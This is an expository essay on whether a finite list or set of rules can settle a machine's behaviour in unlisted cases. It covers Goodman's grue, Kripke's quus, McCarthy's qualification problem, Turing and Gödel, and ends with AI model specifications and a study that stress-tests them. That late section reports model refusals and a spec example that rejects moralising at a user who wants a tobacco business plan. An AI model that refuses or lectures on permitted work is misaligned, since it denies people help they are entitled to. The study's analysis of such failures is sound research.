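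Some philosophers, including James Van Cleve and David Papineau, think induction can legitimately be used to defend itself. They distinguish an argument that includes its conclusion among its premises from one that merely uses the rule it defends, such as "Induction has usually worked, so it will usually work." But bad rules can support themselves in the same way. A counterinductivist, who expects observed patterns to reverse, can admit that his predictions have mostly failed and conclude, by his own rule, that they will mostly succeed. Papineau grants that the argument for induction would not persuade a sceptic. It shows only that people who already trust induction are consistent in doing so.

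P. F. Strawson thought the demand for a justification of induction was confused. We can check whether an act is legal by consulting the law, but it makes no sense to ask whether the legal system as a whole is legal. Similarly, he argued, being reasonable means having good evidence of the usual kind. This describes the standards people apply but gives no reason to expect those standards to succeed, and Strawson accepted that whether induction will keep working is a separate question of fact.

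Hans Reichenbach instead proposed a policy of always expecting the frequency observed so far. He compared it to a doctor's advice that an operation may not save the patient, but that nothing else could. If the frequency of an event settles down in the long run, someone who follows this policy will eventually come close to the true frequency. But many other rules also succeed in the long run, and they allow any prediction about the next case, which is the one that matters when a visitor is waiting for a reply.

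Gerhard Schurz developed Reichenbach's idea into a method that engineers can program. It compares the track records of all the available prediction methods and combines their predictions, giving more weight to those that have done better. Henderson reports a proof that its long-run success rate approaches that of the best available method, whatever the data turn out to be. The guarantee is relative, since the best available method may be poor. The machine also needs the outcome of each prediction, and a machine that imitates a particular person will seldom be given what she would have said.

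### Goodman's "grue"

Even if we grant that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, we still have to say in what respect. The fact that someone has been under forty on every birthday so far is no reason to expect them to be under forty on the next one. "Continue as before" also doesn't always pick out one continuation of a series. After 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, most people would write 32. But these are also the largest numbers of pieces into which a circle can be divided by placing one, two, three, four or five points on its edge and joining every pair with a straight line. With six points the largest number is 31, so 31 also continues the series.

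The American philosopher Nelson Goodman generalised the difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. If t is midnight at the end of this year, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we infer that all emeralds are green, we expect those first examined next year to be green, but if we infer that all emeralds are grue, we expect them to be blue. No emerald would have to change colour, since the blue ones would have been blue all along.

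The engineers could likewise define a word for answers that are right when the question is on their list and wrong when it is not. All thousand of the machine's answers fit this word as well as they fit "right". Answers to more questions from the list would support both descriptions equally. An answer to a question outside the list would distinguish the two, but the engineers could then define a new word that counted that question as listed.

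*Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains why the matter isn't settled by the usual first response, that "grue" is artificial because its definition refers to two colours and a time. Whether a word looks complicated depends on which words we start with. Suppose that "bleen" applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to other things if they are green. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would be the word whose definition refers to a time.

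Probability theory does not remove the problem either. "All green" and "all grue" both predict with certainty that an emerald examined this year will be green. When two hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their own probabilities unchanged. Someone who thought "all green" a million times likelier than "all grue" before seeing any emeralds should still think so after seeing a thousand. That preference is sensible, but it did not come from those emeralds.

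### Entrenchment and natural properties

Goodman's own solution was to look at how people have used words in past predictions. They have used "green" in many predictions, both successful and unsuccessful, and "grue" in hardly any, so "green" is better entrenched. When two hypotheses fit all the evidence and conflict about new cases, we should prefer the one whose terms are better entrenched.

An obvious objection to Goodman's solution is that it describes our habits without giving us a reason to trust them. If our ancestors had made predictions with "grue", the same principle would favour "grue". Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, is surprised that philosophers have paid so little attention to the solution. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that it is inadequate.

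The objection matters less to someone building a machine to behave like people. If people extend their words to new cases in a certain way, the machine should too, whether or not they have a good reason. The builder can also learn from the written record which descriptions are entrenched, meaning that people use them to make predictions, and can prefer those when a list leaves several continuations open. The written record helps less with new words and subjects. It is also a finite list of past uses, and it fits more than one account of how people will use their words in the future.

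Others hold that "green" is better because it names a real similarity between things. W. V. Quine thought that we can legitimately extend only predicates that correspond to natural kinds, the groupings that exist in nature. Emeralds are beryl coloured green by traces of chromium, sometimes with vanadium. The chromium does not depend on when anyone looks, so we have no reason to expect next year's emeralds to be blue.

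This gives a reason where entrenchment gave only a history, but we still need induction to discover which properties are the natural ones. Chemists thought being unreactive was one such property of xenon, because every sample they had tried had failed to react. Then, on 23 March 1962, Neil Bartlett made the gas combine with platinum hexafluoride. Someone who had described xenon as "unreactive if tested before 23 March 1962 and reactive otherwise" would have predicted that result, though the chemists would have thought the description ridiculous. The gas reacted because Bartlett used a reagent that nobody had tried on xenon before, not because of the date. The earlier failures, however many there were, did not cover that reagent.

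Natural properties help a builder most when conversation is about things like emeralds and xenon. It is less clear how they could help determine the right reply to a joke or an insult. Two insults are similar largely because people take them in similar ways, so for these replies the builder has to go back to studying people.

### Kripke's "quus"

So far the person whom the machine is meant to match has served as a fixed standard. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) puts that standard in doubt. His argument, which he drew from the *Philosophical Investigations* of Ludwig Wittgenstein, is about someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. We ask her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic tells her that, if she is to use "plus" as she always has, she should say 5. Perhaps what she meant by "plus" was a different function, "quus", defined as follows:

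- If x and y are both less than 57, x quus y = x + y.
- Otherwise, x quus y = 5.

All her earlier sums fit both functions. They are a partial list, and 68 + 57 is not on it.

She might reply that she was following a method she had learned, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together. The sceptic will ask how she knows she did not use "count" to mean an operation that matches counting for small heaps and gives 5 for larger ones. She has counted only finitely many heaps. Any rule she offers for interpreting her earlier rule contains words that she has also used only finitely many times, so the same question arises.

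The earlier arguments concerned what someone could infer from limited evidence. Kripke's sceptic allows unlimited knowledge of a speaker's past behaviour and of everything that has ever gone through her mind, and claims that even this would not show that she meant addition by "plus". If he is right, the list is incomplete because no fact would complete it, not just because nobody has found one.

### Dispositions and the practice of a community

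The most direct reply is that she meant plus because she was disposed to say 125 if asked. Kripke objected that dispositions are finite, since nobody could live long enough to add two sufficiently long numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and if their dispositions determined what they meant, a regular mistake would count as the correct answer to some other function. His main complaint was that what she is disposed to say doesn't determine what she should say, as meaning is supposed to.

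An adding machine doesn't solve the problem. It too can handle only numbers up to a certain size, and it can break down. We can call an output a malfunction only if we know which function the machine was supposed to compute. For that we look to its designer, who is in the same position as the woman doing the sum.

These objections have less force when the aim is to match behaviour. A machine that duplicates Aunt Bertha must duplicate her mistakes too, and say what she would say whether she meant plus or quus. A machine that matches a population needs to match the proportion of people who would say 125. Both aims require only dispositions, which a behaviour function describes. Kripke's argument is more of a problem when the aim is to give sensible replies, because someone has to decide what counts as sensible in cases nobody has considered.

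The builder is therefore trying to match Aunt Bertha's dispositions, but he does not know what they all are. The sums she has already done do not entail her answer to the next one. He can ask her, which adds one entry to the list, or try to predict her answer from a theory of how she thinks. Such a theory would go beyond the list, and he would need inductive evidence for it.

Kripke's proposal, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, was that no fact about her alone makes 125 correct. We are entitled to say that she means addition because her answers agree with those other people expect, and a pupil who kept answering 5 would not count as having learned to add. Most commentators find the paradox in Wittgenstein's text, but few think Wittgenstein held Kripke's view of it. John McDowell reads him as rejecting the paradox because it depends on a mistaken assumption, that understanding a rule always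 means interpreting it. On McDowell's account, people trained in the practice of adding add without interpreting the rule.

Unlike Aunt Bertha's past, a community gives the builder a way to correct the machine. If the machine answers 5, people will object, and the builder can add their answer to the list. This suits the aim of sensible replies particularly well, since the machine has to meet people's standard of what is sensible. But the community's past practice is also finite, and there are sums that nobody has ever done. Kripke and McDowell both rely on people agreeing when they reach a new sum, but neither gives the builder a method for reproducing that agreement. McDowell comes closest with his remark about training, though he leaves open what a learner must be like for the training to work.

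### What the arguments exclude

If "settle" means "entail", no partial list settles the remaining cases. For every possible response to an unlisted input, some behaviour function fits the whole list and gives that response. No reply to Hume, Goodman or Kripke changes that. The most persuasive replies add something from outside the list, such as a starting probability, the history of a word, the chemistry of emeralds or the reactions of other people.

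Even a small added premise of this kind can settle the remaining cases. Suppose the twenty questions ask whether each number from 1 to 20 is even, and the makers know that the right answer depends only on whether the number is divisible by two. Then only four functions are possible: yes to all, no to all, yes to only the even numbers, or yes to only the odd numbers. Two entries, one for an even number and one for an odd number, determine the other eighteen. The inference is now deductive, but the makers can be no more confident in its conclusion than they are in the added premise.

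The arguments also do not show that such premises are usually false, or that people who rely on them usually guess badly. Two strangers who learned arithmetic from different books, and have done few of the same sums, will both say that 68 + 57 is 125. Their agreement would be very unlikely if they were guided only by the sums they had done. They must share some way of extending their examples to new cases, whether it comes from human nature, their teachers or both. They would agree less often about what to say to a grieving friend, and a machine that had to continue a list of such replies would have less to guide it.

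## The view that a finite set of rules can replace the list

Three rules are enough to define infinitely many English sentences:

1. "It is raining" is a sentence.
2. If X is a sentence, so is "Tommy thinks that X".
3. If X is a sentence, so is "Mother doubts that X".

Rule 1 gives one sentence. Applying rule 2 or rule 3 to it gives two more, applying either rule to those gives four, and in general there are 2^k sentences with k added layers. At a hundred layers there are about 10^30. Nobody has to list these sentences, because anyone who has the rules can work out by deduction whether a string of words is one. For example, "Tommy thinks that Mother doubts that it is raining" is a sentence because rule 1 gives "it is raining", rule 3 adds "Mother doubts that", and rule 2 adds "Tommy thinks that".

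The school method of addition uses a finite set of rules to fix the answer to sums of any length. It needs only a table of a hundred single-digit sums and an instruction to carry. Someone who thinks a finite criterion could specify human behaviour can therefore agree that no partial list settles the cases it leaves out, and reply that the machine's makers should have written rules instead. The machine could then deduce the answer to a new question rather than guess.

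Rules can be shorter than the list only if the behaviour has a pattern. There are about a million behaviour functions for twenty yes-or-no questions. If we write each set of rules as a binary string, only about a thousand strings have fewer than ten digits, so rules that short can pick out at most about one in a thousand of these functions. For most of the others, the shortest rules are nearly as long as the list of twenty answers. Addition has a pattern that makes its rules very short, but we can't infer from this that human conversation has one, because that depends on facts about people.

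### Covering every input

Finite rules that give some response to every input are easy to write. Weizenbaum's ELIZA, as Block describes it, did this in about two hundred lines of code. The program ranks its key words, with "father" above "everybody", so it answers "My father is afraid of everybody" with a question about the father. It also swaps pronouns, turning "You don't agree with me" into "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" If a remark contains no key word, the program may return to an earlier remark, such as one about "my boyfriend", or give a stock reply such as "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or me?"

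ELIZA therefore has a complete behaviour function and, unlike a tape of stored conversations, never runs out of responses. It impressed Weizenbaum's secretary enough that she asked him to leave the room while she used it. But it rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do. To replace the list, a finite set of rules must always produce acceptable responses. A grammar doesn't supply such rules either, since it defines what counts as a sentence without determining which sentence to say.

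Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He roughly estimated that at this rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years could finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". They would write about 10^9 digits, which is the storage capacity he expected the game to need. That is a large project but a possible one, whereas nobody could write the 10^750 replies in Block's tree. Turing preferred to educate a machine, but others tried to write the rules.

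### McCarthy's advice taker

John McCarthy, who with Shannon had raised the objection about stored responses, described a program called the advice taker in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959). People would tell it facts in a logical language, and it would deduce what to do. In his main example, a man is at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The program has premises about where the desk, the car and the airport are, and where one can walk and drive. It deduces that he should walk to the car and drive to the airport. If it did something foolish, its makers could correct it by adding a sentence, without rewriting the program.

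The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel heard McCarthy present the idea and denied that the conclusion followed. A taxi might be cheaper, he said, or the man might cancel his flight. McCarthy's premises establish only that walking and driving would get the man to the airport. To deduce that he should go that way, the program would need further premises about cost, convenience and everything else that might make another plan better.

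For decades, researchers in symbolic AI pursued this programme by building systems that represent knowledge as explicit statements and reason from them. Their expert systems were useful in narrow fields where specialists could state most of what mattered. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began a much larger project, Cyc, whose staff wrote millions of statements of common sense by hand. No system built this way converses as freely as language models, which learn from text. This is good evidence that the rules are hard to write, though it doesn't prove that a larger or better-organised effort would fail.

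### The qualification problem

Turing's example of a rule, to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, shows one reason for the difficulty. A fault might turn both lights on at once. A driver might then decide that it is safest to stop, but Turing expected that decision to cause some further difficulty later. For instance, if the fault lasts all night, drivers who follow a rule to stop when both lights are on will have to wait until morning.

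Suppose we try to write out when a driver should go:

- Go if the light is green.
- Go if the light is green and the red light is off.
- Go if the light is green, the red light is off and nobody is crossing.
- Go if the light is green, the red light is off, nobody is crossing and no police officer is signalling to stop.

The list is still incomplete, because an ambulance might be coming or the road beyond the junction might have collapsed. The exceptions also have exceptions. A driver should stop for an officer's raised hand unless the officer is waving to a friend, and for an object in the road unless it is a sheet of newspaper. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. An ordinary rule depends on too many conditions to state, and its author will not have thought of some of them.

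McCarthy dealt with the exceptions by putting them all into one clause, so that the rule becomes "go if the light is green and nothing is abnormal". The program treats the situation as normal unless its information implies otherwise. Drivers do something similar, since they don't check for a collapsed road at every junction. McCarthy published a formal version, called circumscription, in 1980.

However, this remedy gives up deduction. If a conclusion follows deductively from some premises, it still follows when we add another premise. With McCarthy's clause, the program concludes "go" from "the light is green" but withdraws that conclusion when we add "a child is in the road". If a child is in the road and the program has no record of it, its premises may all be true and its conclusion false. The program also needs a way to classify a child, but not a newspaper, as abnormal in the relevant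 sense, and the list of exceptions was meant to provide this knowledge.

Even simple cases were difficult. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott (who later wrote about lookup tables) considered a story in which someone loads a gun, waits and then fires it at a man. Under the rules, a shot from a loaded gun kills, and things normally stay as they are. People expect the man to die. But the logic also allowed a story in which the gun became unloaded during the wait and the man lived, because that version involved no more abnormal events than the expected one. Logicians found ways to exclude it, usually by adding a principle about which abnormal events to prefer. McDermott, who had worked on the logical programme himself, concluded in the late 1980s that too little of ordinary reasoning is deductive for the programme to succeed.

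### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing mentioned traffic lights when answering what he called the argument from informality of behaviour, and he agreed that nobody could write rules for every eventuality. His opponents argued that if people lived entirely by a fixed set of rules, they would be mere machines, but nobody has such a complete set, so people are not machines. This argument is invalid. It has the same form as arguing that if Tommy were a dog he would be an animal, but he is not a dog, so he is not an animal.

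Turing suspected that people found the argument convincing because they confused "rules of conduct" with "laws of behaviour". He used the first term for precepts that a person can be conscious of and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights", and the second for laws of nature as they apply to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A driver who sees a red and a green light together may have no precept for the situation, but whatever she does, the processes in her eyes, brain and foot may still follow laws of behaviour.

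The argument becomes valid if "laws of behaviour" replaces "rules of conduct", because Turing thought that being governed by such laws is equivalent to being some sort of machine. But then the other premise, that there is no complete set of laws, is much harder to defend. We can see that our rules of conduct don't cover every situation, but to know that there are no complete laws of behaviour, we would have to search for them scientifically, and Turing could think of no circumstances in which we could say that we had searched enough.

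Turing supported this with a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, which used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, the program replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its response to a number they had not tried. Trying every number, at two seconds each, would take more than 500 million years. Turing knew the program's complete laws because he had written them, but someone who saw only its behaviour might never find them.

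The example supports Turing against his opponents, but it is less encouraging for anyone who wants to specify a person's behaviour with rules, because it shows that finite rules can exist even when observers have no practical way of discovering them from behaviour. Any digital computer that conversed like a person would also be following finite instructions. This includes a trained language model, whose instructions use billions of numbers that no programmer chose. So if a computer can match human behaviour, a finite set of rules can too. People still disagree about whether anyone could write those rules down from what they know about how to behave.

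### Lewis Carroll's regress

A written rule also has no effect until someone or something applies it. Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford, made this point in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles and the Tortoise discuss an argument about a triangle:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are things that are equal to the same.
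- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept it. Achilles asks him to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it and Achilles writes it down, but the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z. He asks for another statement, D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He grants that too, and Achilles keeps filling the notebook, but the Tortoise never accepts Z.

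On the usual diagnosis, Achilles mistakenly treats a rule of inference as another premise. To draw a conclusion, the Tortoise has to apply the rule to his premises, and adding more premises is no substitute for applying it. Kripke's sceptic asked which rule a person has been following, whereas Carroll's Tortoise agrees about the rule and still fails to act on it.

A machine's makers can stop this regress by building the machine to carry out certain steps without consulting a further rule. Turing described how this could work for commands. Suppose the machine stores "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true". From these it may derive the command "Do your homework now". The machine is built to start on the homework once it has classed this command as well established, so it does not need a stored rule to obey commands.

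This ends the regress for a computer, but the written rules are never the whole specification, because someone must specify separately how the machine works on them. Turing also noted that the rules of logic usually allow a great many steps and don't determine which one to take. From "It is raining", a reasoner can validly infer "It is raining or Tommy is a dog", and go on producing similar conclusions indefinitely. Turing thought the choice of steps distinguishes a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, though both may be sound. The rules of deduction exclude invalid steps, but a machine that must answer a question within thirty seconds also needs a way to pick useful ones. He suggested adding rules for this, such as not using a slower method when another is known to be quicker, and thought the machine might arrive at some of them itself by induction.

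### The objection from Gödel's theorem

A different objection is that people can do things that no system of deduction can. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent set of axioms includes ordinary arithmetic and a machine could list the axioms, then there is a true arithmetical sentence G that cannot be proved from them. He constructed G to be true if and only if the axioms do not prove it.

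The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this result in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) to argue that minds are not machines. Suppose someone claims that a certain machine has all of Lucas's mathematical abilities. The statements of arithmetic it can prove are the theorems of some such set of axioms, so it can't prove the corresponding G. Lucas can see that G is true, so he can do something the machine can't. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and proposed that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer could simulate. If he is right, some human abilities are beyond any finite set of rules a machine could follow.

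The weak point in Lucas's argument is the premise that the axioms are consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows that if the axioms are consistent, G is true, but the machine can prove this too. To assert G itself, Lucas has to know that the axioms are consistent, and if they really capture everything he can prove, it is not clear how he could know that. Hilary Putnam made this objection before Lucas's paper appeared. Experts have also been wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that they led to a contradiction.

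Lucas replied that people make mistakes but are not inconsistent in the way that a set of axioms can be. Every statement follows from contradictory axioms, whereas a person who notices a contradiction gives up at least one of the claims that led to it. This is a fair description of people, but a programmer could make a machine withdraw claims in the same way. The machine would then no longer assert all the theorems of a fixed set of axioms, and Gödel's theorem would not apply to its assertions in the way that Lucas needs.

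Turing had answered a similar argument in 1950, using his own theorem about machines. In a reconstruction of his version, M is any machine that answers yes-or-no questions, and D is a machine that responds to every question by asking M, "Will D ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" D then gives the opposite of M's answer. Either answer from M is therefore wrong, so M can avoid error only by never answering.

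Turing accepted this limitation and denied that it gave people any advantage. He wrote that nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of such limits, and that people give wrong answers too often themselves to take much pleasure in a machine's mistake. Someone who finds a question that one machine gets wrong has also shown superiority only over that machine, since another might answer correctly. He had told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that theorems of this kind apply to machines that are supposed to be infallible, and do not establish how much intelligence a machine might show if it is not supposed to be infallible.

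This reply is especially strong when the aim is to match human behaviour, because a machine that never made mistakes would fail to do so. People also face sentences like Gödel's. C. H. Whiteley pointed out that Lucas cannot consistently assert "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", although other people can see that it is true. For conversations of a fixed length, a complete list of the mathematician's replies, if they are definite, would answer the objection. At most, Lucas and Penrose could show that no machine has a mathematician's capacity when we ignore time limits.

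### Simulating a person from physics

If laws of behaviour exist, the most fundamental ones are presumably the laws of physics. Block imagined a computer that starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in someone's body and calculates how those particles will move. It includes the energy reaching the senses, such as light from the screen showing the judge's questions, and works out what the person's fingers will type. He assumed Newtonian mechanics for convenience. The laws would determine a reply to every question, so the machine's makers would not need a list of responses or any precepts about conversation.

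The machine would also need much less storage than the list. A human body contains roughly 10^28 atoms. Recording each atom's position and velocity as six ten-digit numbers would take about 6 × 10^29 digits, which is far beyond any computer but tiny compared with 10^750 replies. Block also noticed that a longer conversation needs no more apparatus. The simulation keeps solving the same equations, so it could run for a decade as well as for an hour.

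Block doubted that such a machine was physically possible, and suspected that no computer could do the calculations even if God supplied the starting positions. He thought a machine that used a theory of the person's neurons was closer to being possible, and one that used a theory of her psychology closer still. In his example, someone asks who your favourite philosopher is and you say "Heraclitus". A robot built to duplicate you converts the question into a description of its sound, and deduces from a theory of your psychology that you would make the noise "Heraclitus".

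Once such a machine has its laws and starting state, it only has to deduce what follows. The induction comes earlier, because people believe the laws of physics on the basis of experiments on a limited number of cases, and a future theory of neurons would rest on similar evidence. The machine's makers would also have to measure the particular person's starting state, which no law supplies. Hume's and Goodman's questions therefore apply to the makers' evidence for the theory instead of to the machine's next reply. This is still an improvement, since physicists have tested their laws in far more varied conditions than anyone could test a conversing machine, but the specification is no more certain than the evidence for it.

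Small errors of measurement could also matter. Turing observed that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. If an error in the simulated brain doubled every second, it would grow by a factor of about 10^18 in a minute. But approximate knowledge of a digital computer's state is enough to predict its behaviour, because it moves between clearly separate states. Nobody knows how much a brain's choice of words depends on such small differences. Modern physics, unlike Block's Newtonian version, also gives only probabilities for some events.

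Because of these errors, a system could not predict exactly what Aunt Bertha will say, but it might still produce the sort of thing she says. Turing made a similar point about the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuously varying quantities and made small errors. A digital computer could not predict its exact answers. But if asked for the value of π, the computer could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, a simulation of a person might get the probabilities of that person's replies about right but often get the particular reply wrong.

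### Written specifications for language models

Nobody can build Block's simulation, but developers of language models do write rules of conduct for them. These rules describe how an assistant should respond and are not meant to make a model match a particular person or population. They are therefore closest to the standard of sensible replies, but with many requirements that no ordinary person has to meet.

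OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) starts from goals that can conflict, such as being useful to people and preventing serious harm, and directs the model to handle conflicts by a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every instruction has a level of authority and that the model should give priority to the higher level. A safety rule therefore overrides a user's request for help in making a bomb, but a user's request to be insulted for fun overrides a lower-level default against abuse. A few hard rules hold whatever users or developers want, while the defaults apply until someone changes them.

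For unclear cases, OpenAI adds lists of considerations and worked examples. Before taking an action with side effects, a model should consider factors such as whether it could reverse the action and whether the action is proportionate to the task, without following a mechanical formula. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable reply provides the plan, and the unacceptable one begins by asking the user to justify the business ethically.

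OpenAI compares the document to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs courts to interpret it. It also expects that explicit rules will never capture some of what matters, such as skill in communicating uncertainty and avoiding bad surprises. It still rejects the idea that a capable model needs only to be told to be helpful and safe, because people disagree about what that means and intelligence alone does not settle which values should prevail. Written rules also let people outside the company see what it decided and argue about it.

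Anthropic puts more weight on judgement than on rules in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models. It grants that rules are predictable, make violations easy to identify and are harder to talk a model out of, but argues that they often fail to anticipate situations and can produce bad results when a model follows them rigidly where they don't serve their purpose. It therefore generally prefers to explain its reasons and cultivate good values. It keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping someone make biological weapons, for cases where a mistake could be catastrophic.

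The companies disagree about how much to write down, but both accept Turing's view that rules of conduct cannot cover every eventuality. A few absolute prohibitions are consistent with this view, because a model can always obey a prohibition by refusing, provided it recognises the forbidden case, whereas a rule for giving a good answer has to determine what the answer should contain.

### Testing a specification where its principles conflict

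Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases that such documents fail to settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user who is about to address his board wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will "definitely" halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers also made versions in which the user favoured one value or the other, and ended up with more than 410,000 scenarios.

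Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored every answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value, took the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement, and counted 1.5 or more as high. If six answers scored 1 and six scored 5, the standard deviation would be 2. In a varied subset of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

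The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the April 2025 Model Spec, the only detailed public specification at the time. Three language models from different companies graded each answer, which failed if at least two rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives the results for 1,000 random scenarios from each group.

| Scenarios | All five models pass | All five models fail |
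|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models broke the rules in 0.7 per cent of scenarios with low disagreement between the models and 9.7 per cent of those with high disagreement. They argue that if five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. In some cases, they found that a model could hardly comply. When a user asked for potentially dangerous information that had legitimate research uses, answering conflicted with the safety rules and refusing conflicted with the principle of assuming good intentions. A chain of command helps when one of the conflicting principles has more authority, but it doesn't rank principles at the same level.

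Part of the difficulty was deciding whether an answer complied with the specification. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. One judge passed it because everything in it was true, while another failed it because omitting two well-established theories conflicted with the requirement to be factually reliable. Both judges had the complete specification, and the researchers thought most such disagreements came from different interpretations of it rather than carelessness.

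These figures do not show how often the specification fails in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to make values conflict. The judges were language models, so some of their disagreement may reflect their own limitations, and the study did not measure how much human judges would agree. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. OpenAI has since revised the specification, and newer models have replaced the ones in the study. The individual conflicts are more persuasive than the percentages, because a reader can check whether two principles require different answers.

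A specification can also leave a choice open when its rules don't conflict. In one scenario, a user who felt in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect himself. The judges passed every answer, although the answers with suggestions are more useful to a frightened person. OpenAI could add a rule about this, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the Model Spec as a document that changes as people find new cases that need specifying. Until someone finds a case and writes the rule, the model's choice between compliant answers depends on what it has learned in training.

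## The view that the machine must learn to generalise from examples

Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of having programmers spend fifty years writing rules for the imitation game. He thought an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, programmers would only have to write the mechanism, and a teacher could fill in the rest with about as much work as a human child requires.

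Turing did not expect the first child program to learn well. The experimenter would teach it, look for the cause of any weakness, change the program and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, but hoped it would be faster because an experimenter doesn't have to rely on random changes. He had taught one such machine a few things, but thought his teaching method was too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

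Turing thought rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching. A machine can be built to repeat whatever it did just before a reward and avoid whatever it did just before a punishment, but each signal conveys very little information. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to give instructions in a symbolic language as well, and he expected the machine to add some rules of its own by "scientific induction".

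Turing noticed that the idea of a learning machine sounds contradictory, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it, yet learning seems to change them. His answer was that the child program stays the same while it alters other, more temporary rules that it stores. The child program therefore fixes the machine's response to every history, including any course of lessons. Even if it contains little at the start, it determines how the machine, once taught, will answer questions its teacher never mentioned.

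### Learning without a bias

A learner with no prior assumptions cannot generalise from examples. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell explained why in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). He considered a learner that starts with every possible way of sorting cases into two classes and discards only those that contradict an example. It classifies a new case by going with the majority of the classifications that remain. These split evenly on every case outside the examples, so the learner can repeat its examples but cannot classify anything else.

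Mitchell used "bias" as a neutral term for any basis for choosing between generalisations other than their fit with the examples. A bias can come from knowledge of the subject, assumptions about how the teacher picks examples, a preference for simple generalisations, or limits on what a program can represent. For example, a program that can only draw straight lines through its data has a strong bias, even if nobody intended one.

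### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved theorems that seem to rule out a single bias that is better than the others on every subject. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with someone who tries to predict, on each of three mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are 2^3 = 8 possible histories. A predictor that always predicts "tasty" makes no mistakes on one history, one mistake on three, two mistakes on three and three mistakes on one. A predictor that predicts "tasty" on the first day and then expects each bowl to be like the last has the same record, but makes its mistakes on different histories. The other 126 possible predictors also have this record. If the eight histories are equally likely, each predictor is wrong half the time on average.

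A similar theorem holds for learning from examples. Suppose any learner A that gives yes-or-no answers is trained on any set of inputs S that omits at least one possible input, with the correct answers supplied by the true function f. A's off-training-set error is the proportion of inputs outside S that it gets wrong after training. If we average this error over every possible f with equal weight, the result is 1/2 for every A. On this average, a learner that chooses the function with the fewest mistakes on its examples does no better than one that chooses the function with the most.

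The result depends on the equal weights, which amount to assuming that an unlisted answer is as likely to be yes as no, whatever the examples were. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) points out that learning is impossible under that assumption. Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers other weights must justify them, since one could choose weights to favour any learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he has given no reason to accept equal weights either, or to suppose that the world assigns probabilities to functions at all. This seems right, since we have no more reason to start by assuming a world without patterns than one with them.

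They defend a weaker claim that doesn't depend on an average. For every learner that relies only on its data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. One such situation is where the true function disagrees with the first learner's answers on every input outside its examples. An absurd second learner that ignores all examples and always outputs that function will make no mistakes there, because its bias happens to be correct.

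Wolpert later emphasised, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), that how well a learner generalises depends on how closely its assumptions about the true function match the functions that actually occur. A machine's makers therefore need a bias that suits people, rather than one that suits every possible world.

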